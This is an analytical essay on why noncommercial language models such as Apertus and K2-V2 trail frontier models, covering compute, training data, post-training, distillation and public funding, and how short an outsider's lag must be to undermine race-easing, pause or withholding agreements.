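Apertus has about as much factual knowledge as K2-V2 but is much worse at mathematics and programming. A general shortage of compute should have reduced its factual knowledge too, which suggests that the gap comes from differences in the models' training data and the final stages of their training.

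### Sparse and dense designs

A sparse model contains many alternative blocks of parameters and sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. It can therefore store much more information than a dense model that needs the same compute per token.

The Swiss team considered a sparse design, but EPFL says that this and several other changes were still too risky when training had to start. Apertus's dense design may explain part of its difference from Kimi K2.5, but none of its difference from K2-V2 or Olmo 3, which are also dense.

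Apertus' other design choices seem efficient. In small experiments that replayed the training text of OLMo 2, Ai2's previous model family, the Apertus design reached a similar prediction error with 46% fewer tokens at one billion parameters and 30% fewer at seven billion. But Apertus 70B still scored well below the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 in mathematics, 39.7 against 53.9, before either model was post-trained.

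K2 Horizon, a sparse model from MBZUAI, is the closest to the frontier among models that noncommercial developers trained themselves. This is weak evidence that sparse designs help, because MBZUAI had also gained another year of experience and made many other changes.

### Legal limits on data

EPFL estimates that the Swiss team lost about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages by respecting website owners' opt-outs. Losing that much text hardly matters, since the team still had enough for 15 trillion tokens. The effect on quality could matter more if publishers of unusually good text are more likely to opt out, but token counts don't measure quality.

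The team also tested the effect of its licence restrictions on post-training data by training an eight-billion-parameter Apertus on a standard collection of example answers, once with all of them and once without those whose licences were too restrictive. Filtering reduced the average over 13 benchmarks from 0.443 to 0.417. Two versions of one exam test, MMLU with step-by-step answers, account for the whole net decline. Under the stricter scoring, the MMLU result fell from 51.3% to 25.3%. Scores rose slightly on arithmetic, from 47.9% to 50.1%, and on the main programming test.

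Legal compliance therefore weakened some skills, but not the ones where Apertus trails K2-V2 most. The experiment used a small, unfinished model, so the effect on the 70-billion-parameter version could differ. It would have to differ a great deal to explain a score of almost zero on AIME.

### Languages

About 40% of Apertus' pretraining text is not in English, while most of the tests above are in English. Even if the other languages contributed nothing to Apertus' English ability, its training would still have used 0.6 × 6.3 × 10²⁴, or 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, on English text, code and mathematics. That is more than the total for DeepSeek-V3 and more than three times the total for Olmo 3 32B.

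The calculation doesn't account for languages competing with other knowledge for space in the model, since parameters that store Romansh grammar can't also store algebra. Even so, it suggests that multilingual training is unlikely to be the main cause, as does the fact that Apertus nearly matches K2-V2 on open-ended English questions.

The kinds of text each team favored are more revealing. Code made up 14% of K2-V2's pretraining text, and Arabic, its main non-English language, about 2%. In the first third of Apertus' training, code was about 3% of the available text and mathematics less than 0.5%. The Swiss team raised both shares later, with code reaching about 8% in the last stage. Slides from CSCS (2026) list multilinguality, compliance and local values as priorities the project wanted the freedom to pursue, so the team probably accepted some of this tradeoff knowingly.

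### Post-training and reasoning

Apertus' post-training used about four million example conversations, then training on which answers people or other models would rate higher. EPFL lists reinforcement learning with automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, as future work. This method produced much of the progress in reasoning models after 2024, so its absence seems an obvious explanation for Apertus' weakness.

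K2-V2 complicates the explanation because it scored 70% on AIME with supervised examples alone. *K2-V2* attributes much of the model's reasoning ability to mid-training. The team collected more than 250 million mathematical problems, had open models write solutions that included their reasoning, and added demonstrations of habits such as planning and checking for errors. With a suitable prompt, the model scored nearly 50% on AIME before post-training.

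The main difference seems to be that K2-V2 was trained on a lot of step-by-step reasoning and the first Apertus was not. Reinforcement learning can further improve a model trained this way, as Ai2 found when it extended the run for Olmo 3.1, but it works much better when the model can already solve some of the problems.

This took little compute by the standards of these projects. K2-V2's mid-training on 2.7 trillion tokens took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost about $2 million at Ai2's price and efficiency. The whole stage needed less than a fifth of the compute the Swiss team had already used for pretraining. Writing the solutions was an additional cost, and K2-V2 depended on other developers' models to do it.

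Apertus 1.5 later gained a reasoning mode and improved at mathematics, but it remained far behind K2 Think V2, MBZUAI's reasoning model built on K2-V2. Adding reasoning late therefore did not make up for the other differences between the models.

### Experiments and staff

The Swiss team put most of its compute into one run. If its allocation was only 10 million GPU hours, training Apertus 70B used 60% of it, leaving at most 40% for the smaller Apertus, the models for other fields and all experiments. Ai2 estimates that exploration alone can take 80% of a developer's compute.

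One possible consequence is a badly chosen learning rate, the setting that controls how much the model changes after each batch of text. Developers usually lower it near the end of training, and benchmark scores jump. Apertus 70B showed no large jump. EPFL's main hypothesis is that the peak rate was too low, and it says the tight schedule left too little time for the large-scale experiments needed to find a better one. K2-V2's peak rate was about 15 times higher. The rates aren't directly comparable because the two teams used different optimisers (the algorithms that turn errors into adjustments), but a difference that large makes the hypothesis more plausible.

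Money could have paid for more trial runs, and earlier experience could have made some of them unnecessary. MBZUAI had already trained a first K2 model and reused that model's approach to dividing the work among chips. Ai2 developed the Olmo 3 recipe on models with seven billion parameters or fewer, then applied it quickly at 32 billion. The Swiss universities, by contrast, had not trained a model of Apertus's scale before.

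Team size explains less of the lag. Interconnects mentions more than 60 authors and many support staff for Olmo 3. The Swiss report credits about 100 people, 17 of them in the core team, but many were students and researchers with other duties, and teaching the next generation was one of the project's stated aims. A company can keep a smaller group working full time on one model, then use what the group learned on the next. Neither team's author list shows how many full-time jobs it represents, so we can't properly compare staffing.

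### Training on a public supercomputer

Commercial AI clusters are used only for AI, whereas Alps also serves weather forecasting, climate research and physics. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) describes how much work it took to make Alps suitable for training Apertus.

Storage was the most persistent problem. The training data filled 63 terabytes, and thousands of chips read it at once from disks that other projects were using. When those projects were busy, training slowed. The engineers moved the data to faster solid-state storage and kept the ordinary disks for checkpoints, which the system writes in long, continuous streams.

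The GH200 chips also caused problems. Their processor and GPU share memory, and the operating system sometimes filled the GPU's part with cached files until training crashed. Another fault repeatedly crashed machines during long jobs. Linux developers had fixed it in 2022, but the newest version that CSCS had approved for Alps still contained it. During data collection, requests for websites' current crawling rules looked like an attack to outside internet providers, which could have led them to block the whole centre.

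Faults that were rare in small jobs became frequent in large ones. During reinforcement learning, two programs on the same machine occasionally picked the same network port and crashed. The chance of this was about 0.6% for a small job but nearly 80% across 256 machines (1 − 0.994²⁵⁶). The software for this stage was also so immature that building one version of the working environment could take eight to ten hours, and the engineers needed many versions.

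None of this directly explains why Apertus got less from its compute than K2-V2. A stalled chip adds to the cost of training without changing the number of useful operations. The system also ran well by the end. Coles and colleagues measured 723 tokens per second per chip on 4,096 chips, about 80% of the speed perfect scaling from a small job would give. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens would take 59 days.

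The indirect effect was lost time. The team pretrained both Apertus models from March to early August 2025 and released them in early September. A storm interrupted the lake-water cooling, and the team had to share the machine with work for a supercomputing prize. The 70-billion-parameter model finished pretraining first, so its post-training could begin before August, but the deadline left little time for the slow experiments that reinforcement learning needs.

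One advantage of using a shared machine was that CSCS could move chips from other uses to Apertus as the release date approached, without buying or renting more. A university with a fixed cluster of its own could not have done this.

### How much of the lag money explains

The budget for a final training run explains little of the lag. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with less compute than the Swiss model Apertus used and about one eleventh of the speculative figure for GPT-5, yet Kimi K2.5 was less than six months behind closed models. A team with Moonshot's skills and data could therefore have used Apertus's compute to build a model roughly six months behind the frontier.

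If those six months are the part of the lag that comes from smaller final runs, then smaller runs explain about half of K2 Horizon's lag of ten to thirteen months, between a third and three fifths of Olmo 3.1's, and no more than a quarter of Apertus 1.5's. These estimates are rough, and Olmo's share is probably too low because Ai2 had only a fifth of K2.5's compute. All three also depend on Moonshot's experience and on whatever it learned from stronger models, including by distillation.

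Comparing Apertus with K2-V2 gives a separate estimate. K2 Think V2 was about 13 months behind the frontier on the one mathematics test available, while Apertus 1.5 was at least 25 months behind overall. The comparison is loose because the tests differ, but it suggests that about a year of Apertus's lag, and possibly more, came from inexperience, the choice of training text and late work on reasoning.

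Some of those causes still depend partly on money. More compute would have let the Swiss team test learning rates and sparse designs before committing millions of GPU hours to one run, and higher salaries might have kept experienced engineers on the project. The billions that frontier companies spend on experiments may matter more than the size of their final runs. Public figures don't allow a separate estimate of that effect, because the compute table includes neither Moonshot's total research spending nor the value of what it learned from other developers.

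Premise 2, that budgets cause the lag, is therefore too simple. Limited budgets make it hard for a noncommercial developer to lead, but the K2 models show that a university institute can get within about a year of the frontier without frontier-scale spending. A team that has already paid for a training run as large as Apertus could shorten its lag by choosing better training text and adding a stage of reasoning training, at a fraction of the original cost.

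## What widens the lag and what narrows it

Premise 2 is a forecast that noncommercial models will stay at least as far behind as they are now. A developer's progress depends on how much compute it has and how much ability it gets out of each operation. The leading companies usually find ways to get more out of each operation first, and their methods reach other developers later. Compute and ability per operation are enough for a simple model of the lag.

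### A model of the lag

Assume that a model's score rises by a fixed number of points whenever its effective compute grows tenfold. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by know-how, meaning the ability a developer gets per operation. Define four quantities, the first three in powers of ten:

- R is the frontier's compute advantage over the follower, so a tenfold advantage is 1.
- c is the yearly growth of frontier compute.
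- a is the yearly growth of know-how at the frontier.
- d is the number of years that know-how takes to reach the follower.

The follower trails by R in compute and by a × d in know-how, and the frontier advances by c + a each year. So

lag in years = (R + a × d) ÷ (c + a).

Suppose frontier compute grows fourfold a year (c = 0.60) and know-how threefold (a = 0.48). A follower that has a tenth of the frontier's compute and gets its know-how six months late is then just under 14 months behind (1.24 ÷ 1.08 = 1.15 years). Whether that lag grows or shrinks depends on how fast the follower's own compute grows.

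| Follower's compute each year | Change in lag per year (months) | Lag after two years (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | +6.7 | 27 |
| × 1.4 | +5.1 | 24 |
| × 4 | 0 | 14 |
| × 8 | −3.3 | 7 |

The follower has to quadruple its compute every year just to stay 14 months behind. Each doubling of compute beyond that takes 3.3 months off the lag. Cutting the know-how delay from six months to three shortens it by only 1.3 months.

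The compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. This doesn't shorten the lag by itself, because the leaders benefit first, but it does bring any fixed level of ability within followers' reach. The follower in the second row would match today's frontier in about two years, even though its lag would have grown to 24 months by then. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year or less.

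The recent past fits the model reasonably well. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tentatively concludes that the capability gap between Chinese and American developers has changed little because the overall compute gap has changed little. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, had expected the leaders' far larger resources to produce a wider margin, and suggested that the logarithmic relation between compute and performance might explain why they had not. However, the model leaves out the cycles in the real lag, which Cloutier and colleagues describe as a leader jumping ahead with a new method and the others then copying it.

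### Grants against frontier spending

Most research grants are fixed sums. Ai2's $152 million covers five years, so the compute it buys each year grows only as fast as chips become cheaper. If a dollar buys 40% more compute each year, Ai2 is in the second row of the table and falls about five months further behind the frontier each year.

Companies' spending is growing much faster than that. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the largest cloud companies' capital spending had quadrupled since GPT-4's release. It also estimated that demand for running AI models was growing much faster than the supply of computing capacity. Lambert (2026) wrote in *Interconnects* in November that start-ups serving open models were struggling to get chips because Anthropic and OpenAI were buying so much capacity. If the shortage keeps rental prices up, the 40% is optimistic.

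The cost of large models was among the reported reasons that Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, stepped down in March 2026 after two and a half years. This account comes from the board chair, Bill Hilf, not from Farhadi. Hilf told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to do research at the frontier of large-scale AI. Asked why Farhadi could not do that at Ai2, Hilf said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit" and called the cost extraordinary. He added that the board had to weigh whether trying to keep pace was the best use of philanthropic money.

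Microsoft then hired Farhadi for its Superintelligence team, along with Hanna Hajishirzi, who led both Olmo and the $152 million project, and Ranjay Krishna, who specializes in models that handle images as well as text. The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI* linked the moves to a change at Ai2's main backer, the $3.1 billion Fund for Science and Technology. People who spoke to GeekWire said the fund is replacing general annual support with grants for specific proposals, and they expect it to favor practical applications over building open models. The fund's spokesperson said Ai2's mission was unchanged and the fund was still developing its strategy.

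Ai2 is still working on language models. Hilf said that all its 2026 programmes were fully funded and that the $152 million award was unaffected. Iz Beltagy, a member of the original Olmo team, has returned as a research lead. But Lambert, who led Olmo's post-training, also left. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, he recalled that after Olmo 3 it was clear changes were coming, and that he never got another big post-training project started. In the model's terms, Ai2 kept its compute but lost some of the people who turn it into ability.

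The next award may be harder to win. Nvidia supplied about half of the current one, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, strongly supported open models. Huang resigned in November 2026, and Lambert thinks the company's generous funding for such models will very likely end.

### How fast know-how spreads

A small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI cites both cases as evidence that a follower can copy an advance without paying for the research behind it, partly because knowing that something is possible makes it worth attempting. Epoch doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Once a follower knows what to do, a training run might still take another three months. Leaders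 can also copy followers, especially those that publish everything.

Secrecy is one cause of delay, but a lab can also be slow to act on methods it already knows. Ai2 helped invent reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the training method behind many reasoning models, and named it in late 2024, but Interconnects admits that Ai2 was too slow to react to reasoning models. The team had hoped to release Olmo 3 by June or July 2025, but it came out in November.

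The lag of the Swiss model Apertus 1.5 suggests that the know-how delay can be much longer than six months. If frontier compute has grown fourfold a year since GPT-5, Apertus 1.5 had about a thirtieth of the frontier's compute when it came out in July 2026. That shortfall would explain roughly 17 months of its lag, which was at least 25 months. To account for the rest, the know-how delay would have to be about a year and a half.

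Open training software shortens the delay for everyone who uses it. In October 2026 Ai2 released Olmo-core 3, a redesigned set of training tools for large sparse models. A tested public system would reduce the risk that deterred the Swiss team from using a sparse design for the first Apertus model. But developers still need chips and training data, and Ai2 had not released a new Olmo model by the end of November.

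In post-training, by contrast, the lag is widening. When Lambert left Ai2, he wrote that fully open post-training recipes were about as far behind as they had ever been, and falling further behind. In October he launched Trillium Labs, which Interconnects' *Breaking down the latest AI news with real-world frontier model experience* describes as a nonprofit for the open science of frontier AI. The lab is too new to have changed the trend.

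Noncommercial models lag partly because post-training now depends on environments, which are simulated workplaces or software systems where a model practises tasks. According to Lambert, the leading American companies pay enormous sums for new environments, and followers buy the same ones later at a steep discount. A university could also buy them at a discount if sellers offered it the same terms, but it would still get each environment after the leaders had used it.

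The effect appears when evaluators test newer kinds of work. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index around office work, harder programming and science. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had ranked about fourth on the old index, but eight closed models scored higher than it on the new one. Lambert noted that open models were furthest behind on the science tests.

### Companies' use of their own models in research

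Companies can also speed up their own research with their best models, including unreleased ones. In April 2026 Epoch AI described the gains as perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected them to grow over the next few years. According to Lambert, by October Anthropic and OpenAI were concentrating mainly on their largest customers and on internal uses such as automating AI research.

How automated research affects the lag depends on whether its discoveries spread. Suppose it raises the growth of know-how from threefold to ninefold a year. If followers still learn everything after six months, a developer with a tenth of the compute ends up 11 months behind instead of 14. The lag shrinks because copying now brings the developer more progress, but its score gap still widens by about a fifth. If the companies keep their methods to themselves and the delay grows to a year, the lag rises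 to 15 months and the score gap widens by almost 60% instead. With a delay of about ten months, the lag would stay at 14 months.

Faster research therefore clearly threatens to widen the gap in scores, but it is less certain to widen the gap in months. That probably depends on how secretive the leading companies are, and they have strong reasons to be secretive. A noncommercial developer also has fewer strong models to do research with, unless it rents them from the companies it is trying to follow.

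### Distillation

Distillation lets a follower use a leader's finished model instead of its methods, and it can be very cheap. DeepSeek distilled its R1 reasoning model into smaller Qwen models by training them on about 4 billion tokens of R1's output. For a student with 32 billion parameters, this training takes roughly 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At Ai2's efficiency and price, it would take about 700 GPU hours and cost $1,400, plus the cost of generating the text with R1.

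A student model gets much of its teacher's ability, but smaller students get less. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. Its 32-billion-parameter student scored 62.1%, and its 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 33.8%.

Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad ability several-fold, probably by less than ten. Models distilled from R1 needed at least hundreds of times less pretraining compute on mathematics, but only several times less on science questions. Epoch takes sixfold as an upper limit for broader ability because Olmo 3 needed a sixth of its rivals' training tokens, and distillation was only one part of its recipe.

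In the model, a fivefold saving cuts the lag of a follower with a tenth of the frontier's compute from 14 months to six. That is close to what Moonshot achieved with Kimi K2.5, though skilled staff and good data could have had the same effect as distillation. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, whom Lambert quotes, thinks Moonshot's researchers are probably as good as those at the American companies and lack only compute.

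In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, The Next Web reported. Anthropic had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax earlier that year. An unnamed US official told Reuters that the government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several, which fits Epoch's estimate better.

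Noncommercial developers such as MBZUAI and Ai2 often distil from other developers' open models. If the Chinese companies distilled American models, the institutes that distilled the Chinese models have indirectly learned from the American ones too. A successful defence against distillation would then slow the Chinese companies first and universities later. Anthropic and OpenAI both published posts on such defences in the autumn of 2026. They could also reserve their strongest models for selected customers, which would leave other developers to distil from older models.

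Lambert expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning takes over, because a model then learns more from its own attempts than from a teacher's answers. That would favor developers who can afford long training runs in good environments. For now, distillation still does more than anything else to help developers who train their own weights on a small budget.

### Companies' weights as a starting point

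An institute that improves a company's model doesn't need to match the company's compute, so its prospects depend on what companies publish.

Meta has changed course twice. After years of publishing the weights of its Llama models, it released Muse Spark in April 2026 as a closed model. According to SemiAnalysis, Muse Spark trailed the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 on most benchmarks. In August, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer and said it would do the same for Muse Spark 1.2, which Fortune (2026) described as Meta's most advanced model on the market. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that the Muse Spark weights would follow within weeks. By mid-October, Interconnects was saying that American open weights were back.

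Other companies have been just as changeable. Alibaba has leaned towards closed releases, while Baidu dropped its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek-R1. Amazon, which had shut its AGI laboratory in July 2026, surprised observers on 1 December by releasing Ergo, an open-weight model of about a trillion parameters. Lambert estimated that Ergo was six months behind the closed frontier. Until then, the best American open-weight models had been eight or nine months behind, and the best Chinese ones four to six.

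Ergo matters most to institutes that may lose access to Chinese weights. After Kimi K3's release, the Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI* reported that the White House and Congress were considering proposals to ban or severely limit such models. Previously, an American nonprofit that could use only American weights would have been up to 11 or 12 months behind the frontier after three months of further work. If it started from Ergo on the day of Ergo's release, it would be at most nine months behind after the same work.

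Licences are becoming stricter, though. Amazon's bans certain uses and requires some users to share revenue, and Lambert and his co-host, Florian Brand, see such terms becoming more common. A nonprofit with no sales may owe nothing, but companies that adopt its version of a model might have to pay, which would make the nonprofit's work less useful to them.

Noncommercial developers have shown that they can post-train very large models. Ai2 (2025) called Tülu 3 405B the first use of fully open post-training recipes at the largest scale. As long as at least one strong company keeps publishing its models, post-training those models keeps noncommercial developers from falling far behind the best open models, even if the models they train from scratch fall far behind.

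### Public money

Governments have announced enough spending to change these calculations, but most of it will go to companies or to uses other than open language models.

The European Union already gives noncommercial developers such as EuroLLM time on its supercomputers, but larger investments are still only planned. According to Xinhua, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said in November 2026 that Europe intends to have seven AI gigafactories (very large computing centres) for about €30 billion. One percent of that would be €300 million, roughly twice Ai2's whole award. How much public institutes benefit depends on how much time the gigafactories reserve for them.

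President Trump created the Genesis Mission, an American programme for AI in science, by executive order in November 2025. It requires the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and data, with companies such as OpenAI and Nvidia as partners. The laboratories are noncommercial, but the programme is mainly for scientific discovery rather than for producing general-purpose open models. Ai2's award from the National Science Foundation is the clearer case of American public money for an open developer.

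The biggest computing projects in the Gulf serve companies. The Abu Dhabi company G42 is building a one-gigawatt computing cluster for OpenAI, the first stage of a planned five-gigawatt campus. Abu Dhabi funds the institutes MBZUAI and TII separately. Because its government can supply power and chips on this scale, it could give either institute a frontier-sized cluster without a new construction programme, but it has announced no plan to do so.

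The Asian programmes pay for models more directly. In 2025, South Korea chose five company-led teams to compete for computing support, with universities as partners at most. India subsidises chips for start-ups such as Sarvam AI and funds BharatGen, a public project led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. Japan's industry ministry mainly supports companies, but its National Institute of Informatics leads LLM-jp, a noncommercial project that has published a model with 172 billion parameters. India and Japan therefore already fund noncommercial developers, though with budgets far below a frontier company's.

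### What it would take to come within six months

For developers that train their own weights, the forces that widen the lag are currently stronger than those that narrow it. Distillation gives a large but mostly one-time advantage, which can't keep offsetting frontier compute that quadruples every year. Without rapidly growing budgets, most noncommercial developers will probably fall further behind, so Premise 2 is a good forecast for them.

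MBZUAI is the most likely exception. K2 Horizon was roughly ten to thirteen months behind the frontier, so MBZUAI would have to make up four to seven months. In the model, that takes two to four times as much compute relative to the frontier. To catch up that much within a year, while frontier compute quadruples, MBZUAI would need about 8 to 16 times the compute it used for K2 Horizon. Better methods or more distillation could replace some of that compute.

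The cost for a new entrant is very uncertain. A developer that learns frontier techniques six months late needs half the frontier's compute to build a model that is six months behind, or a tenth if distillation and good data cut its compute needs fivefold. If frontier runs have grown fourfold a year since GPT-5 and Grok 4, a run a tenth the size of a frontier run would now cost about $75 million to $650 million at $2 per GPU hour, counting only the final run. A rich state could pay that, but a developer funded by research grants could not, unless the lower figure is right and a single project gets most of the grant money.

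Building on a company's weights is far cheaper and mainly requires speed. Kimi K3 was 4.7 months behind the frontier when its weights were due for release. An institute that started that day would have had about 39 days to publish its own version and still be within six months of the frontier. Shanghai AI Laboratory spent about three months on Intern-S1, including extra training on five trillion tokens. A shorter round of post-training could fit into 39 days, especially if the institute had prepared its data and software in advance.

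## How short a lag must be to upset an agreement

According to Premise 3, a developer far behind the frontier cannot weaken an agreement. Members of an agreement may want to stop racing each other, to pause frontier development for a time, or to keep a dangerous ability out of public hands. An outsider (a developer not bound by the agreement) can undermine any of these aims, but how short its lag must be depends on the aim.

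### Easing a race

Companies that agree to ease a race take precautions they would otherwise skip, which slows them down. They can keep this up as long as no outsider looks likely to overtake them. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) calculated how close a rival must be to change a leader's behavior.

In their race model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A rival's success is therefore as good as the team's own when e is 0 and as bad as a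 disaster when e is 1.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ. It then compares two options:

- It can overtake the leader and succeed with a probability of about s − Δ.
- It can let the leader win, which is worth s × (1 − e) on average.

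Overtaking is not worth the risk as long as s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ ÷ e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level (s) of up to Δ ÷ e, or complete safety once Δ is at least e. For example, with a lead (Δ) of 0.3 and an enmity (e) of 0.6, it takes half of the possible precautions and has a 50% chance of causing a disaster.

The race model has no calendar, but it converts to months fairly easily. One unit of capability is the advantage a team gets by dropping all its precautions. If full precautions cost the leader T months, a rival that lags by L months is behind by L ÷ T units. So the rival affects the leader's safety only if

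L < e × T.

Suppose the members of an agreement test each new model for six months, and enmity is at its maximum of 1. An outsider then matters if it is less than six months behind. Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind at launch, which would reduce the leader's safety level to 0.73. A developer ten months behind would have no effect. If testing took a year instead, an outsider less than 12 months behind would matter, which might include MBZUAI's K2 Horizon, at roughly ten to thirteen months behind.

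The lower an outsider's enmity, the shorter its lag must be to upset an agreement. An outsider that doesn't mind who wins has no reason to cut corners to get ahead, so the leader has no reason to fear it. The Swiss AI Initiative says that it isn't competing with frontier companies. If its enmity were 0.25, it would have to come within six weeks of the leaders to affect a six-month testing rule. A state institute whose government wanted to beat a foreign rival would have higher enmity, so it could affect the rule from further behind.

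Competition for customers leads to a similar threshold. If members hold back each model for six months, an outsider less than six months behind their best internal models can offer something better than anything they sell. Some companies could already do this. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier in early December. Noncommercial models trained from scratch are much further behind.

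An agreement can also make outsiders more important. Without one, the leader's closest rival is usually another frontier company. If the frontier companies coordinate well enough to act as one team, the best outsider becomes their closest rival, and its lag determines how careful the group can be while staying ahead. The group is still better off, since its lead over the outsider is larger than the members' leads over each other. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams for a similar reason.

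They also found that additional teams usually increase the danger, but this doesn't count against ignoring a university that everyone knows to be a year or more behind. When enmity is 1 and every team draws its capability at random between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five, because the best two teams tend to be closer together when there are more draws. The university's capability is not a random draw, and it is too far behind to narrow the gap between the top two.

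A weak outsider matters more if nobody knows that it is weak. When each team knows only its own capability x, the race model gives a safety level of x ÷ (en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams and e is the enmity between them. At an enmity of 1, the safety level is x ÷ n. A team with a capability of 2 would then take full precautions against one rival but only two thirds of them against two, regardless of the second rival's actual capability. Noncommercial developers mostly avoid this problem by publishing their models and test results. The problem would return if a state institute prepared a very large training run in private.

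### Pausing the frontier

If members stop training stronger models, the frontier stands still while outsiders keep improving. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 ECI points a year,

months to catch up = 12 × score gap ÷ 14.

At this pace, a follower 8 points behind, the average gap for the best open models in early 2026, would need about 7 months to close the gap. K2 Horizon's lag of ten to thirteen months corresponds to roughly 12 to 15 points. A follower 30 points behind would need about 26 months, and Apertus 1.5 was an estimated 33 points or more behind Claude Fable 5.

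Followers' progress would probably not stay at 14 points a year, because it depends partly on the leaders. A pause would leave followers with nothing new to copy. But it could also speed them up, because the paused companies would need fewer chips for training, and researchers who wanted to keep building stronger models might move to developers that were still building them.

The table illustrates how much the pace matters, and its figures are not forecasts. In the last column, the follower starts out gaining 14 points a year, 6 from its own work and 8 from copying. As the gap narrows, the gain from copying shrinks in proportion.

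| Score gap at the start | 14 points a year | 7 points a year | 21 points a year | Copying fades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 7 months | 14 months | 5 months | 10 months |
| 15 points | 13 months | 26 months | 9 months | 19 months |
| 30 points | 26 months | 51 months | 17 months | 38 months |

Even the slower columns may be too fast for a developer on a fixed research grant. Take a follower with a tenth of the frontier's compute that learns new methods six months late. Under the earlier assumptions about compute and know-how, it is about 16 points behind. Once the frontier stops, the follower can learn the missing methods within six months, but it still needs ten times as much compute. If its compute grows by 40% a year, that takes almost seven years. If its compute quadruples every year, as the frontier's did, it takes 20 months. (Discoveries of its own would shorten both times.)

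A government could also supply the tenfold increase all at once, as Abu Dhabi more or less did for Falcon 180B. The follower would then need only enough time to learn the methods and run the training. So for noncommercial developers, the catch-up time depends less on today's score gap than on whether someone decides to pay during the pause. A pause might even encourage this, because a state that could never have afforded to keep up with an advancing frontier might be able to afford to catch up once it stops.

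An outsider matters to a pause if it can catch up before the pause ends. An outsider improving by 14 points a year could do so during a six-month pause if it started less than 7 points behind, or during a two-year pause if it started less than 28 points behind. If the pause has no end date, every outsider that keeps improving will eventually matter. The members would probably become nervous before an outsider caught up, since they would need time to restart their own training.

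### Withholding a dangerous ability

Both aims so far concern an outsider's position relative to the frontier, whereas withholding concerns a fixed level of ability. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, draws this distinction in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She writes that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any given model falls quickly once someone has built it. So a rule about the frontier only has to cover the few developers who can afford the largest training runs, while a rule meant to stop novices from getting help with a biological weapon has to cover more developers every year.

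Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) describe the same process in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. As chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance (the "access effect"), and everyone's budget buys better performance than before (the "performance effect"). The biggest spenders therefore tend to discover new abilities first and can stay ahead even as older abilities spread. An agreement among these leaders is useful because they are the first to see a danger and usually the first who have to decide what to do about it.

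Suppose a training run costs $500 million, better methods cut the compute needed to match it by two-thirds each year, and a dollar buys 40% more compute each year. The cost of reaching the same ability then falls by a factor of 4.2 a year, to $119 million after one year, $28 million after two and less than $7 million after three. The final training run of the Swiss model Apertus 70B cost about $12 million, so a noncommercial developer could afford to reproduce the withheld ability in about three years, plus the time it takes the methods to reach it.

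So an agreement to withhold an ability delays its spread but does not prevent it. Toner calls this delay an adaptation buffer, the time between when people can see that an ability is coming and when anyone can use it. Defenders can use that time to fix software, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment or develop vaccines. UK AISI likewise treats open models' lag in cyber abilities as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare.

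The condition for success is then simple. Let D be the number of months defenders need, and W the number of months of warning they get before a member first builds the model. Withholding works if

W + L ≥ D,

where L is the number of months until the first outsider publishes a comparable model. An outsider matters if its lag is shorter than D − W. Suppose a defence programme takes two years and tests gave six months of warning. Any outsider less than 18 months behind could then release the ability too early. K2 Horizon would be inside this threshold and Apertus 1.5 outside it.

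Withholding a model can make L longer than the usual lag, because followers can't distil from it without access. But this works only if nobody else sells a comparable model in the meantime.

Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short, particularly if several threats arrive at once or a new technique suddenly improves models that people have already downloaded. She also confines her argument to misuse. She is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control, because it has no experience with machines more capable than people. If that is the danger, defenders may need an indefinite amount of time, which would make any finite lag too short. Any finite lag is also too short for the Seoul promise, because the promise has no end date.

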